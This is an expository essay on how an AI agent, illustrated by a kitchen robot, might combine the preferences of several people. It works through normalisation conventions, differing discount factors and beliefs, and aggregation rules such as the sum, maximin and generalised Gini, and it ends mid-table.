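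Range normalisation favours people like Bob, who divide the options into good ones and bad ones. Nearly every choice between a good option and a bad one involves his whole range, while someone who draws finer distinctions usually has only a fraction of her range at stake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an extreme example from a related problem, where one person is unsure which moral theory is right. Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1% to a theory on which lying is always wrong and little else matters. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have equal ranges, lying is as bad on the second as going from the best of those worlds to the worst is on the first, so she has to tell the truth.

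Variance normalisation favours people who care about something rare. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely options. If a student likes one of them and is indifferent among the rest, her values have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so after normalisation her favourite beats the others by about ten units. For a student who likes fifty and dislikes fifty, the gap is two units. When the rare option comes up, the first student has five times the influence of the second.

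Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the methods by whether they give everyone an "equal say". They also reject two other conventions on this test. One makes the distance between the average and worst options the same for everyone, and the other does this for the average and best options. Each convention gives unequal say to two people whose values are mirror images, one with a few terrible options and the other with a few wonderful ones. They then formalise "equal say" in two ways. Their main argument for variance normalisation is that it is the only method they can derive from reasonable axioms under both.

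The results of both surviving conventions depend on which options are listed. Adding an option E, worth 0 to Alice and −1 to Bob, doubles Bob's range and so halves the rescaled gaps between his other options, even though nobody would choose E. With equal ranges, the totals become 1.5 for A and 1.05 for B, and the robot switches to A. Variance normalisation is also sensitive to duplicate options. If the designer lists A twice, perhaps because the broom could stand on the left or the right, Alice's standard deviation rises to 0.48 and Bob's falls slightly to 0.49. The totals are then 2.14 for B and 2.07 for A, so listing Alice's favourite twice makes the robot switch from A to B. The designer can avoid this by giving each option a probability and splitting A's between the two copies, but she then has to justify the probabilities.

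One of Arrow's axioms forbids this sort of dependence on irrelevant alternatives, and Dhillon and Mertens weaken that axiom more than any other. They have good reason to, because evidence that Alice prefers A to B more strongly than Bob prefers B to A has to come from how each of them compares A and B with other alternatives. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that no normalisation that always gives a Pareto-optimal outcome can avoid this dependence, unless one person decides everything.

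The same source reports that none of these conventions is immune to lying either. A convention stops Bob from gaining influence by multiplying all his numbers by ten, but he can still gain it by changing their relative sizes. With equal variances, Alice's choice, A, beats Bob's choice, B, when he is honest. If he claims that C and D are both worth 0.5 to him, the standard deviation of his reported values falls to 0.35, the total for B rises to 2.95, and B wins.

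The designer must also decide whether to normalise once, over all the situations the robot might face, or separately for each decision. Normalising for each decision is easier, but it can make the robot cycle between options. With only two options, equal ranges give one point to each person's preferred option, so the rule becomes a majority vote. Suppose three students rank the places for a pan. The first prefers the low shelf, then the high shelf, then the hob; the second prefers the high shelf, then the hob, then the low shelf; and the third prefers the hob, then the low shelf, then the high shelf. Two of the three prefer the low shelf to the high one, two prefer the high shelf to the hob, and two prefer the hob to the low shelf. A robot that compares the pan's present place with one alternative at a time could keep moving it indefinitely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every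 method of this kind can produce such cycles. Normalising for each decision also gives an allergic student no more influence over peanut dust than over the choice of radio station.

Another proposal takes the smallest improvement a person can notice, called a just-noticeable difference, as the common unit. *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* traces the study of these differences back to the mid-nineteenth century. The unit can be measured, but a student who can distinguish twenty degrees of cleanliness would get five times as much say as one who can distinguish four, and it is hard to see why noticing finer differences should give her more influence.

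### The utility monster

Normalisation is partly a defence against the utility monster, which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974 as an objection to adding up utilities. The monster gains more from every resource than other people lose by giving it up, so giving it everything produces the largest total. In the residence, a student who gains 100 from having the kitchen to herself would outweigh eleven others who each lose 5, every evening. If everyone's values are rescaled to the same range of 1, she gains at most 1, even if nothing matters more to her than the kitchen. If losing the kitchen costs each of the others a tenth of their range, they lose 1.1 in total, and the robot keeps the kitchen open.

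The same calculation shrinks the claims of people who have more at stake. In an earlier example, a clean kitchen was worth 5 to an allergic student and a contaminated one −15, a range of 20. If her flatmate cares only about the radio and has a range of 2, giving them equal ranges makes the wrong station count as much as a kitchen that could put the student in hospital. Variance normalisation might help her if dangerous kitchens are rare, but it would help someone just as much if their complaint were trivial but equally rare.

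Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what normalisation is for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes: (1) to describe how strongly people feel, (2) to be fair by deliberately ignoring real differences in strength, and (3) to reach a settlement when there is no fact about whose feelings are stronger. If the purpose is the first, equal ranges are wrong about the allergic student on any ordinary view. A designer who chooses equal ranges for either of the other two can still give the allergic student a larger caring weight, but she then relies on the comparison of strengths that equal ranges were supposed to replace.

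### When the exchange rate is uncertain

A designer who follows Harsanyi will have an uncertain estimate of the exchange rate, and if she averages over the possible rates, the person the robot should favour can depend on whose points she uses. Suppose she thinks one of Bob's points is equally likely to be worth ten of Alice's or a tenth of one. On average it is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 0.1 = 5.05 of Alice's points, so the robot should favour Bob. If she works in Bob's points instead, one of Alice's is worth either a tenth of his or ten of his, which also averages 5.05, so the robot should favour Alice.

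This is a version of the two-envelope problem. In the original puzzle, one envelope holds twice as much money as the other. Whichever one you hold, the other seems to contain either double or half as much, which averages to 1.25 times as much, so swapping seems better even if you have just swapped. Here the two calculations give exchange rates of 5.05 and 1/5.05, which differ by a factor of about 25.

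Averaging exchange rates is only safe if the unit held fixed is worth the same in every case. Let $a$ and $b$ be the worth of a point to Alice and to Bob, measured in some third unit. To calculate its expected total, the robot needs $\mathbb{E}[b]/\mathbb{E}[a]$, which generally differs from $\mathbb{E}[b/a]$. Suppose Alice is known to be an ordinary person and Bob is equally likely to be very intense or very placid. Then $a$ is 1, $b$ is 10 or 0.1, and Bob's points should count 5.05 times as much as Alice's. If Bob is the ordinary one and Alice's intensity is uncertain, her points should count 5.05 times as much as his. The possible ratios and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine the right weights.

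The formula of Alamdari and colleagues makes this choice implicitly. If a designer lists Bob's value function twice, once multiplied by 10 and once by 0.1, the robot averages the two in units of its own reward. This average is right if the designer knows what a robot step is worth and is unsure about Bob. The same entries give the wrong average if she is unsure what a step is worth, for example because each step takes a minute of a cook's time and she doesn't know how much he minds waiting. For a sceptic like Robbins, there is no third unit, so there is no quantity to average.

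### People who discount the future at different rates

A value function adds up rewards over time, so its size also depends on how patient the person is. One point a day for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ) to someone with discount factor γ, which is 10 points at 0.9 and 2 at 0.5. Two students with these discount factors who each get one point a day from the kitchen would therefore add 10 and 2 to the sum. A designer could rescale their values to make them equal, but then a point today would count five times as much for the impatient student as for the patient one.

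Whatever scale the agent uses, people's relative weights change over time if they discount the future at different rates. Suppose the agent gives a patient person and an impatient person equal weights today. Viewed from today, an outcome $t$ steps from now counts $0.9^t$ for the patient person and $0.5^t$ for the impatient one. The patient person's relative weight grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 at every step, so after five steps it is about 19 times what it was.

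*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows what goes wrong if the agent ignores this. In its example, the agent can work or play each day. Work gives 0.3 to an objective with a discount factor of 0.9, and play gives 0.5 to an objective with a discount factor of 0.5. Pitis presents the two objectives as two sides of a procrastinator, but they could equally be the wishes of two housemates.

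| Plan | Patient | Impatient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 2.70 | 0.50 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 2.43 | 0.75 | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow on. If it makes the weights equal again tomorrow, it faces the same table and again prefers to play once before working. Repeating this each day, it plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

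If the agent carries the weights forward, the patient side has a weight of 0.9 tomorrow and the impatient side 0.5. Working from then on is worth 0.9 · 3 = 2.70, and playing once more is worth 0.9 · 2.7 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 2.68, so the agent works, as planned.

### Why the combined reward has to depend on history

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He asks for a way of combining people's preferences that meets four conditions:

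- Each person's preferences, and the combined ones, follow the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so that an expected value can represent them.
- They are also dynamically consistent. Whatever someone prefers today for tomorrow is what they will prefer when tomorrow comes.
- If everyone is indifferent between two plans, so is the combined ranking.
- The method works for any set of individual preferences, and each person's preferences make some difference to the result.

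No method meets all four if people may have different discount factors. The proof calculates one quantity in two ways. Take two plans that begin after the next step, and suppose that the first person is indifferent between them while the second sees a difference of $\Delta$. By a theorem of Harsanyi's, the first and third conditions make the combined value a weighted sum. The second person discounts the difference by $\gamma_2$, so from today's standpoint the combined difference is $w_2 \gamma_2 \Delta$. But the agent can also combine tomorrow's values first, which gives $w_2 \Delta$, and then apply its own discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma$. Dynamic consistency requires the two results to agree:

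$$w_2\,\gamma_2\,\Delta = \gamma_\Sigma\, w_2\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_2.$$

With the roles swapped, the same argument gives $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_1$. The agent's discount factor would have to be 0.9 and 0.5 at once.

The proof assumes that the weights stay the same over time, and Pitis drops this assumption. If the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor at every step, all four conditions hold again. The reward is then no longer Markovian, because it depends on what has happened before as well as on the present state and action. But the agent can store one extra number per person as part of the state instead of remembering its whole history, and ordinary reinforcement learning then works.

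Another solution is to impose a single discount factor on everybody. Alamdari and colleagues in effect do this in both of their formulas. While the robot is cooking, its discount factor applies to everything other people will receive, whether they are patient or not. Their own patience enters only through their value functions, which start when the robot stops. The reward stays Markovian, but if an impatient student has to wait for the kitchen, the formulas discount for that delay at the robot's rate instead of hers. Pitis leaves open whether some "objective" time preference could justify overriding people's own.

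Carrying the weights forward has a drawback. After ten steps the patient person's relative weight is 357 times what it was, and the impatient person hardly counts. She agreed to that at the start, in the sense that she then placed little value on the distant future. But by the tenth day that future is her present, and she cares about it as much as she cared about the first day at the start. Economists call this a dictatorship of the first period, and it looks even worse if the agent serves successive generations.

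Pitis suggests two compromises. The agent can reset the weights every $N$ steps, so the procrastinator plays once every $N$ days. It can also let the old weights fade by mixing a fraction $\eta$ of the carried-forward weight with a fraction $1-\eta$ of the original one at each step. With $\eta = 0.9$ and a combined discount factor of 0.9, the patient person's relative weight rises towards 5 and levels off.

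In Pitis's test of the second idea, the impatient side gradually comes to want only occasional play over ten days. With $\eta = 0$, the agent plays for five days before it settles down, and its plan is worth 2.635 by the standards of the first day. With $\eta = 0.9$, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105 by the same standards. The maximum is 3.2, which requires the agent to ignore the impatient side's change for ever.

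### Finding the best compromise

Pitis's theorem gives the form the reward must take. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study how hard it is to compute the best policy. They fix the weights at the start and maximise the sum of everyone's discounted rewards.

In the paper's main example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate it for $1 million each, after which it earns each $6 million a year. They differ only in their discount factors, which are ⅔ for Alice and ⅓ for Bob. The table gives the discounted payoffs in millions of dollars.

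| When they renovate | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to renovate at once and Bob never does, but the highest total comes from waiting exactly two years. An agent that looks only at the present state of the hotel can't follow that plan, because the hotel looks the same in every year before the renovation. It could toss coins instead. Renovating with a probability of ¼ each year gives 13.67, which is better than either of the plans it could follow without chance or memory. (The paper's wording attaches the ¼ to waiting, but 13.67 is the total for a ¼ chance of renovating.)

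Bahmani and colleagues prove, however, that the best policy needs to keep track only of the number of steps so far. Their algorithm starts with the distant future, where the most patient person's interests outweigh everyone else's, and finds the best policy for that person. If several policies tie, it chooses among them by what is best for the next most patient person, and so on. It then finds a step after which departing from this policy can no longer raise the total, and works backwards from there to find the best action at each earlier step.

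This takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem, provided that the discount factors aren't too close together. When they are close, the impatient person's advantage takes very long to fade. In one example with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the opening stretch lasts 762 steps. With factors that agree to four decimal places, it lasts 120,324. Requiring a policy without memory doesn't make the problem easier, because deciding whether any such policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, which means an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The total may also be lower than with a policy that uses memory.

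The total the algorithm maximises still depends on the units. If the designer counted Bob's millions double, Bob would keep the unrenovated hotel for longer. The result also guarantees that the agent eventually follows the most patient person's plan if that person has any positive weight.

### People who expect different things

Differences in belief can shift the weights in much the same way, as in the cake example, where priority went to whoever had predicted the colour better. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives the general rule for two parties who build a machine together and disagree about how the world works. For any Pareto-optimal policy, the weight on party $j$ after the machine has made some observations is proportional to

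$$w_j \cdot P_j(\text{observations} \mid \text{actions so far}),$$

where $w_j$ is the starting weight and $P_j$ is the probability that party $j$'s own beliefs gave to what the machine saw. The machine must also use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party.

Critch and Russell compare the arrangement to a bet on the year Michael Jackson was born. The year doesn't affect anything else Alice or Bob might do, but once they have bet $100 on it, it matters to whoever has to pay.

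The obvious objection is that the arrangement penalizes people for being badly informed. Suppose the robot notes each evening whether the kitchen is busy at ten. Alice has lived in the residence for years and assigns 80% probability to what actually happens, while Bob has just moved in and assigns it 40%. Her weight relative to his doubles every evening, so after five evenings it has grown 32-fold. If Bob has the peanut allergy, his less accurate predictions about the kitchen have reduced the weight of his safety relative to her convenience to 1/32 of what it was.

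Bob accepted the terms, or would have, but he did so because he expected Alice to be the one who was wrong, and they can't both be right about that. With the cake, each expects more from the bet than from an even split. Yet the bet always gives 30 to one of them and nothing to the other, whereas splitting gives a total of 40 whatever the colour. Philosophers and economists call this spurious unanimity. The two agree on the policy only because they disagree about the facts, and anyone who adds up their utilities using a single set of probabilities would reject it.

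Critch's theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still sees no reason to change their own mind, a condition most housemates could not meet. A newcomer who learned that a long-standing resident disagreed with him about busy evenings would normally defer to her, and the weights would then shift little. Critch and Russell suggest that future systems should help people share information first, perhaps in return for an adjustment of the weights. They also point out that whoever loses the bets must keep honouring the agreement afterwards.

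Pitis objects that the arrangement works poorly when the agent knows more than the people it serves, and would rather combine everyone's probabilities. If the robot applies its own beliefs to both of them, the weights stay as the designer set them, so Bob's allergy keeps its full weight. But people who distrust those beliefs may not want the robot. Critch's paper is largely about that risk. If two countries can't agree on a shared machine's policy, each may rush to build its own, with less time to make it safe.

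## Choosing between the sum, the worst case and rules that favour the worse-off

Even when everyone's values are on one scale, the robot needs an aggregation rule to combine them into one number for each state in which it might leave the kitchen. Alamdari and colleagues use a sum in most of their experiments, but they also describe rules that use only the worst case, count only losses, or favour whoever is doing worst.

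### Five rules and a pot of soup

Suppose the robot can cook some leftover vegetables in a chilli soup or leave them as they are. Bob values the soup at 4. Alice values it at 10 if she likes chilli and at 0 if she can't eat it, and the robot assigns each case a probability of one half. Bob and Alice both value the untouched vegetables at 3.

The rules below use the notation of the indexed formula, with $E_i(s)$ for person $i$'s expected value in the final state $s$.

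Five rules for scoring the state are:

- The expected sum, $\sum_i E_i(s)$.
- The worst value function, $\min V^{(i)}_j(s)$, taken over every guess with a probability above 0.
- The worst-off person by expected value, $\min_i E_i(s)$. Economists call this kind of rule maximin, because the agent maximises a minimum.
- Loss-only, $\sum_i \sum_j P(V_{ij}) \min\!\big(V^{(i)}_j(s),\, V^{(i)}_j(s_0)\big)$, where $s_0$ is the state in which the robot found the kitchen. Losses lower the score, but improvements don't raise it.
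- Generalised Gini, $\sum_k w_k E_{(k)}(s)$, where $E_{(1)}$ is the lowest expected value, $E_{(2)}$ the next lowest, and so on, and $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. A person's weight depends on their rank, so whoever is doing worst gets the largest.

| Rule | Soup | Untouched vegetables | Choice | Needs to know who is who |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | 5 + 4 = 9 | 6 | Soup | No |
| Worst value function | 0 | 3 | Vegetables | No |
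| Worst-off person | 4 | 3 | Soup | Yes |
| Loss-only | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 | 6 | Vegetables | No |
| Gini, weights 2 and 1 | 2 · 4 + 5 = 13 | 9 | Soup | Yes |

The soup raises Alice's expected value to 5 and Bob's to 4, so the three rules that compare expected values choose it, and the Gini rule does so whatever its weights. The other two rules choose the vegetables because Alice may be unable to eat chilli. The loss-only rule counts her possible 10 as 3, so her possible gain cannot offset her possible loss.

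The rules marked "No" also work on a pooled list, where the sum becomes an average. But the loss-only rule needs people's value functions to be kept separate. If a designer averages two students' functions into one, a loss to one student and an equal gain to the other cancel out, so the rule doesn't count the loss.

### Before and after chance resolves

The worst-off-person rule takes the minimum of the expected values, which for the soup is 4. A designer could instead take the expected value of the minimum. If Alice likes chilli, Bob is worst off with 4, and if she doesn't, she is worst off with 0. The average is 2, so the robot would leave the vegetables alone. Philosophers call the first approach *ex ante*, because it compares people's prospects before the outcome is known, and the second *ex post*, because it compares how they end up.

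The ex post version also requires information about how people's results depend on each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 10 or 0 with equal chance. The expected minimum is 5 if they always get the same amount, 2.5 if their results are independent, and 0 if exactly one of them gets the 10. The indexed formula has a separate distribution for each person, so it doesn't distinguish these cases.

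In practice, the robot may use both approaches at once. The rule scores each final state by averaging over what the robot doesn't know about people's wishes. Reinforcement learning then averages those scores over how the robot's actions turn out. Suppose the robot knows exactly what Alice likes, but half the time the chillies turn out too hot for her but not for Bob. The two possible final states now score 4 and 0, for an average of 2, and the robot leaves the vegetables alone under the same worst-off-person rule that led it to choose the soup.

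### Where six agents want the doll

Alamdari and colleagues compared three of the rules in a gridworld with six agents, each with its own door. Each agent wants to come in, play with a doll and leave by the same door, and it loses 1 point per step. Agent 1 goes first, with caring weights of 1 for its own reward and 10 for the value it leaves behind. Its list contains one value function for each agent, all equally probable.

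| Agent 1's reward | Where it leaves the doll |
|---|---|
| Own task only | Nowhere: it takes the doll away |
| Plus its own future value | At its own door |
| Plus expected value | As close as possible to most of the agents |
| Plus worst value function | Where the furthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Plus loss-only | Where it found it, because moving it would harm agent 6 |

Minimising the sum and minimising the worst case can put the doll in very different places. Suppose five people walk to it from doors at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 metres along a corridor. The total distance is smallest if the doll is at 2 metres, where the furthest person has to walk 12. The longest walk is shortest if the doll is at 7 metres, where the furthest person walks 5 metres less but the other four together walk 18 more.

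The experiment can't distinguish the worst value function from the worst-off person, because each agent has only one function on the list. The caring weight of 10 also has a different effect under each rule. Under the average, saving any one agent a step earns agent 1 about 1.7 points. Under the minimum, saving the furthest agent a step earns 10 points, as long as that agent remains the furthest, and saving anyone else a step earns nothing.

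The loss-only rule gives an agent no reason to help. The agent wouldn't preheat the oven for the next user or wipe up peanut dust that was there when it arrived. A designer who distrusts her list of value functions might accept this drawback, because the agent also won't make changes that it wrongly expects people to welcome.

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns a fixed group of people and all the lotteries over a set of outcomes. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it, the theorem has three assumptions:

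1. Each person's ranking of the lotteries follows the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. So does the overall ranking.
3. If everyone ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the overall ranking. If someone also strictly prefers it, the overall ranking does too.

It follows that a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights, represents the overall ranking.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, which later authors repaired. They also give a proof that is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose there are four outcomes and we know the robot's values for three of them.

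| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Bob | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot | 4 | 4 | 3 | ? |

A coin toss between a and b is worth 2 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and so is a coin toss between c and d. Since Alice and Bob are both indifferent between the two tosses, the robot must be too, so its value for d must be 4 + 4 − 3 = 5.

The robot's values for a, b and c give three equations with three unknowns: Alice's weight, Bob's weight and a constant. The solution is 1, 2 and 0. The same weights give 1 · 3 + 2 · 1 = 5 for d, as they must, because d is related to the other outcomes in the same way for everyone. In a larger problem, this step fixes the robot's value for every outcome that depends on the others, and the remaining outcomes always allow a solution for the weights.

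The theorem shows that weights exist, but not what they are. A robot with values of 2, 4, 2 and 4 would also meet all three assumptions, and its weights would be 1 and 1. Greaves therefore calls the result weighted utilitarianism, which is a weaker conclusion than Harsanyi claimed.

Anyone who rejects the sum has to reject one of the assumptions. The loss-only rule and the expected minimum conflict with the third assumption, because they choose the vegetables even though both students have a higher expected value with the soup. The worst-off-person and Gini rules conflict with the second.

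This argument is weaker when the uncertainty is about what people want. If Alice faced a draw for 10 or 0, she might well prefer it to a certain 3. But Alice knows whether she can eat chilli, and if she can't, she has no reason to accept the soup. Her expected value of 5 reflects the robot's ignorance, not a gamble she would take. The third assumption appeals largely because it respects unanimous choices, and here there may be no such choice. Greaves also lists critics who reject it for ordinary lotteries, some because they value equality for its own sake and others because they think people's beliefs about the facts deserve less deference than their tastes.

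### Extra conditions that make the weights equal

Peitler and Schlag derive equal weights by adding anonymity, which means the overall ranking stays the same if people swap preferences. They also need conditions that limit which other options can affect a comparison. Arrow's theorem requires that preferences about unavailable options make no difference, and that removing an option doesn't change the ranking of the rest. No method can meet both conditions along with the others, so Peitler and Schlag relax one at a time.

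They borrow an example to show why the conditions are too strict. Four of five kindergarten children prefer $x$ to $y$, because $x$ gives them 1,001 toys each and $y$ gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness, which $y$ would cure. Anyone who knows only how the children rank $x$ and $y$ would choose $x$. Comparing these options with others in which one of the first four dies shows how little the extra toy matters.

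Peitler and Schlag derive the weights by applying range normalisation and then considering options that are best for one person and worst for everyone else. Each such option has a score equal to the weight of the person it favours. If one option favours Alice and another favours Bob, swapping the two people and then the two options leads back to the original problem. The two options must therefore be equally good, so Alice and Bob must have equal weights.

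The result depends on which condition is relaxed. If each child's scale runs from the worst to the best available option, and only $x$ and $y$ are available, $x$ wins by 4 to 1 and the fifth child dies. If the scale covers every conceivable option, $y$ wins. A designer who wants equal weights for this reason should rescale values over all the states the kitchen could be in, not just the ones the robot can reach tonight. Even then, the weights are equal only after rescaling, and rescaling can understate what is at stake for an allergic student.

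### Diamond's coin toss

Peter Diamond challenged the second of Harsanyi's assumptions in a comment, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). Suppose one portion of cake is left, worth 1 to either student. The robot can give it to Alice or toss a coin to decide who gets it. The total is 1 in both cases, so a robot that maximises the sum has no reason to prefer either option. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Bob a chance.

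The axiom at issue, independence, requires that if one lottery is better than another, it stays better when we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportions. It also implies that if giving the cake to Alice and giving it to Bob are equally good, a coin toss between the two is no better than either.

The dispute matters more than an exact tie suggests. In a tie, a robot that maximises the sum could also toss a coin, but if the cake is worth 5 to Alice and 4 to Bob, it always gives the cake to Alice. A robot that maximises the product of their expected values gives each an even chance, although this lowers the expected total from 5 to 4.5.

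*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) gives this kind of rule a formal basis by replacing independence with two conditions. First, if two lotteries are equally good overall, mixing them in proportions of one third to two thirds is as good as mixing them in proportions of two thirds to one third. Second, if people disagree about which of these two lotteries is better, an even coin toss between them is better than either. Epstein and Segal prove that the overall score must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, such as their product.

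Harsanyi replied in 1975 that artificial lotteries are unnecessary, because people's circumstances already result from "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Another objection is that the argument applies again after every toss. If a toss is better than giving Alice the cake, then after she wins, it seems the robot should toss again instead of giving it to her.

Epstein and Segal answer that two people's claims are no longer equal once both have had a fair chance. In their example, two people share two units of money and one indivisible unit of health, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it. Each person's first unit of money is worth 2 to them and their second is worth 1. The best plan under the product rule is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person then has an expected value of 7, so the product is 49.

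Suppose the first person wins the toss. If the planner now applies the product rule only to the outcomes still possible, sticking to the plan scores 12 · 2 = 24 and giving all the money to the loser scores 10 · 3 = 30, so the planner breaks the plan. If the planner would do this whoever won, each person could expect only 6.5 before the toss. A planner who remembers the toss still counts what would have happened had it gone the other way, so the plan scores 7 · 7 = 49, breaking it scores 6 · 7.5 = 45, and the planner keeps it.

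This answers the charge that a preference for coin tosses is incoherent, but it doesn't show how much total value a fair chance is worth. Lotteries can also guard against partiality, which Epstein and Segal illustrate with a court case about a ship that sank in 1841. The crew had forced some passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge said they should have drawn lots, partly for this reason. A designer who suspects that her robot has learned biased values could use lotteries in the same way.

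However, the robot won't learn to toss coins just because its reward is based on the worst-off person or on Gini weights. The reward scores each final state separately, and in every final state one student has the cake and the other has none. Tossing a coin therefore earns no extra reward, even though each student's prospects improve. To reward the toss, the designer would have to score whole policies by what each person can expect from them, and the robot would also have to remember who lost.

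### Sen's objection to what the sum measures

Amartya Sen accepted that Harsanyi's theorem leads to a sum but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarianism adds up wellbeing, while Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles and may not be proportional to how well their lives go. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection".

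Suppose Alice and Bob rate their satisfaction from 0 to 25 and are cautious about gambles, so that their utilities are the square roots of their ratings. One plan gives Bob a satisfaction of 25 and Alice 0. The other gives each of them 9. The first plan has more total satisfaction, 25 compared with 18, but the second has more total utility, 6 compared with 5. Adding up utilities therefore favours the second plan, which is better for the worse-off person, while a utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would choose the first.

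Harsanyi replied that Sen would have society maximise a weighted sum of these utilities while refusing to call them welfare. He described this as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks this reply missed Sen's point but defends Harsanyi on other grounds. She argues that "wellbeing" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one, and that the dispute is largely about words.

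Sen also considered Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics, according to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015). Harsanyi's theorem starts from a single set of preferences, so it allows the weights to change whenever someone's tastes change. Mongin (1994) proved a version that covers many sets of preferences together and argued that it answers at least one of Sen's main objections.

How the designer obtained the utilities makes a difference to the robot, but what they are called does not. The theorem applies to numbers that describe choices between gambles. The scores a reward model learns from pairwise comparisons instead reflect how consistently people prefer one option to another, so the theorem gives no reason to add them up.

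The distinction also affects whether a sum needs an extra term for equality. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what goals to give a powerful AI, argues that the sum doesn't need one, and points out that intuitions about sharing goods may not apply to utility. (CEV is a proposal to base the AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more.) If two students share two portions of rice, and each values a first portion at 6 and a second at 2, maximising the sum already gives them one portion each. But if Alice's values are 6 and 4 and Bob's are 3 and 1, it gives Alice both portions, for a total of 10 rather than the 9 they would get with one each. Bob gets nothing because he benefits less from food, which many people would consider a reason to help him.

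### When the worst case is very improbable

The worst-value-function rule ignores probabilities unless they are exactly 0. Suppose the robot can disinfect a counter that has peanut dust on it. Its list has three value functions:

| | Probability | Disinfected | Left dusty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allergy | 0.899 | 1 | 0 |
| Peanut allergy | 0.1 | 5 | −15 |
| Violent reaction to the spray | 0.001 | −1,000 | 0 |
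| Expected value | | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| Worst value | | −1,000 | −15 |

The robot disinfects the counter under the average. Under the worst-case rule it leaves the dust, and would still do so if a reaction to the spray were a thousand times less likely. It would clean up only if the designer removed the function for that reaction or set its probability to 0.

A function that is low everywhere can instead make the robot ignore everyone's values. If someone on the list values every possible kitchen at −1,000, and nobody's value is ever lower, all final states get the same score. The robot then has no reason to shut the fridge or wipe the counter, and behaves as if its caring weight were 0. The worst-off-person rule is less sensitive to unlikely guesses, because it averages the guesses about each person. But it fails in the same way if one person is always the worst off and the robot can't help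 them.

If a designer ignored functions with a probability below, say, 1%, one allergic student among 200 might not count, and splitting a function with a probability of 1.5% into two near-copies would remove both. Using the 1st percentile of the values avoids the problem with copies but can still miss the allergic student. The average is also sensitive to extreme guesses. If the designer put the reaction to the spray at −10,000 instead of −1,000, the average would favour the dust too.

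Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls disagreed about how someone would choose between societies without knowing their place in them. Harsanyi assumed that this person had an equal chance of being any member. If they maximise expected utility, they choose the society with the highest average utility. The unindexed formula makes the same calculation if each resident's value function has equal probability. Rawls argued that the person would choose by maximin.

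In *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, Daskal (2015) traces their disagreement to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose $a$ is better than $b$, and $b$ is better than $c$. The axiom says that a gamble between $a$ and $c$ is better than $b$ if the chance of $c$ is small enough. People accept such gambles whenever they cross a road to buy something they could do without. A robot that rejected all such gambles could hardly cook, because any use of the hob carries a small risk of fire.

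### Rules between the sum and the worst case

Generalised Gini weights, which Alamdari and colleagues suggested in 2024 for both individuals and groups, are a compromise between the sum and the worst case. Equal weights give the sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest rank gives the worst-off-person rule. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 from worst-off to best-off, for example, the other people still count even if the robot can't help the worst-off person.

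A formula also prevents a kind of inconsistency that *Measure of Morality* (Wei, 2026) describes. Giving two people 6 each may seem better than giving them 5 and 9, because it is equal. Giving them 6 and 7 is better than 6 each, because one person gains and nobody loses. Yet 5 and 9 may seem better than 6 and 7, because neither split is equal and 5 and 9 has the larger total. These three judgements form a cycle. If a formula gives the lower value a weight of $w$ and the higher value a weight of 1, 6 each beats 5 and 9 only if $w$ is above 3. But 6 and 7 beats 5 and 9 whenever $w$ is above 2, so anyone who accepts the first judgement has to give up the third.

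The compromise has the disadvantage that, unlike the sum, its choice between two options can depend on someone whom neither option affects. Suppose the robot can leave Alice with 1 and Bob with 9, or both with 4, and neither option affects Carol. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the option that the compromise favours depends on how well off Carol is.

| | Alice 1, Bob 9 | Alice 4, Bob 4 |
|---|---|---|
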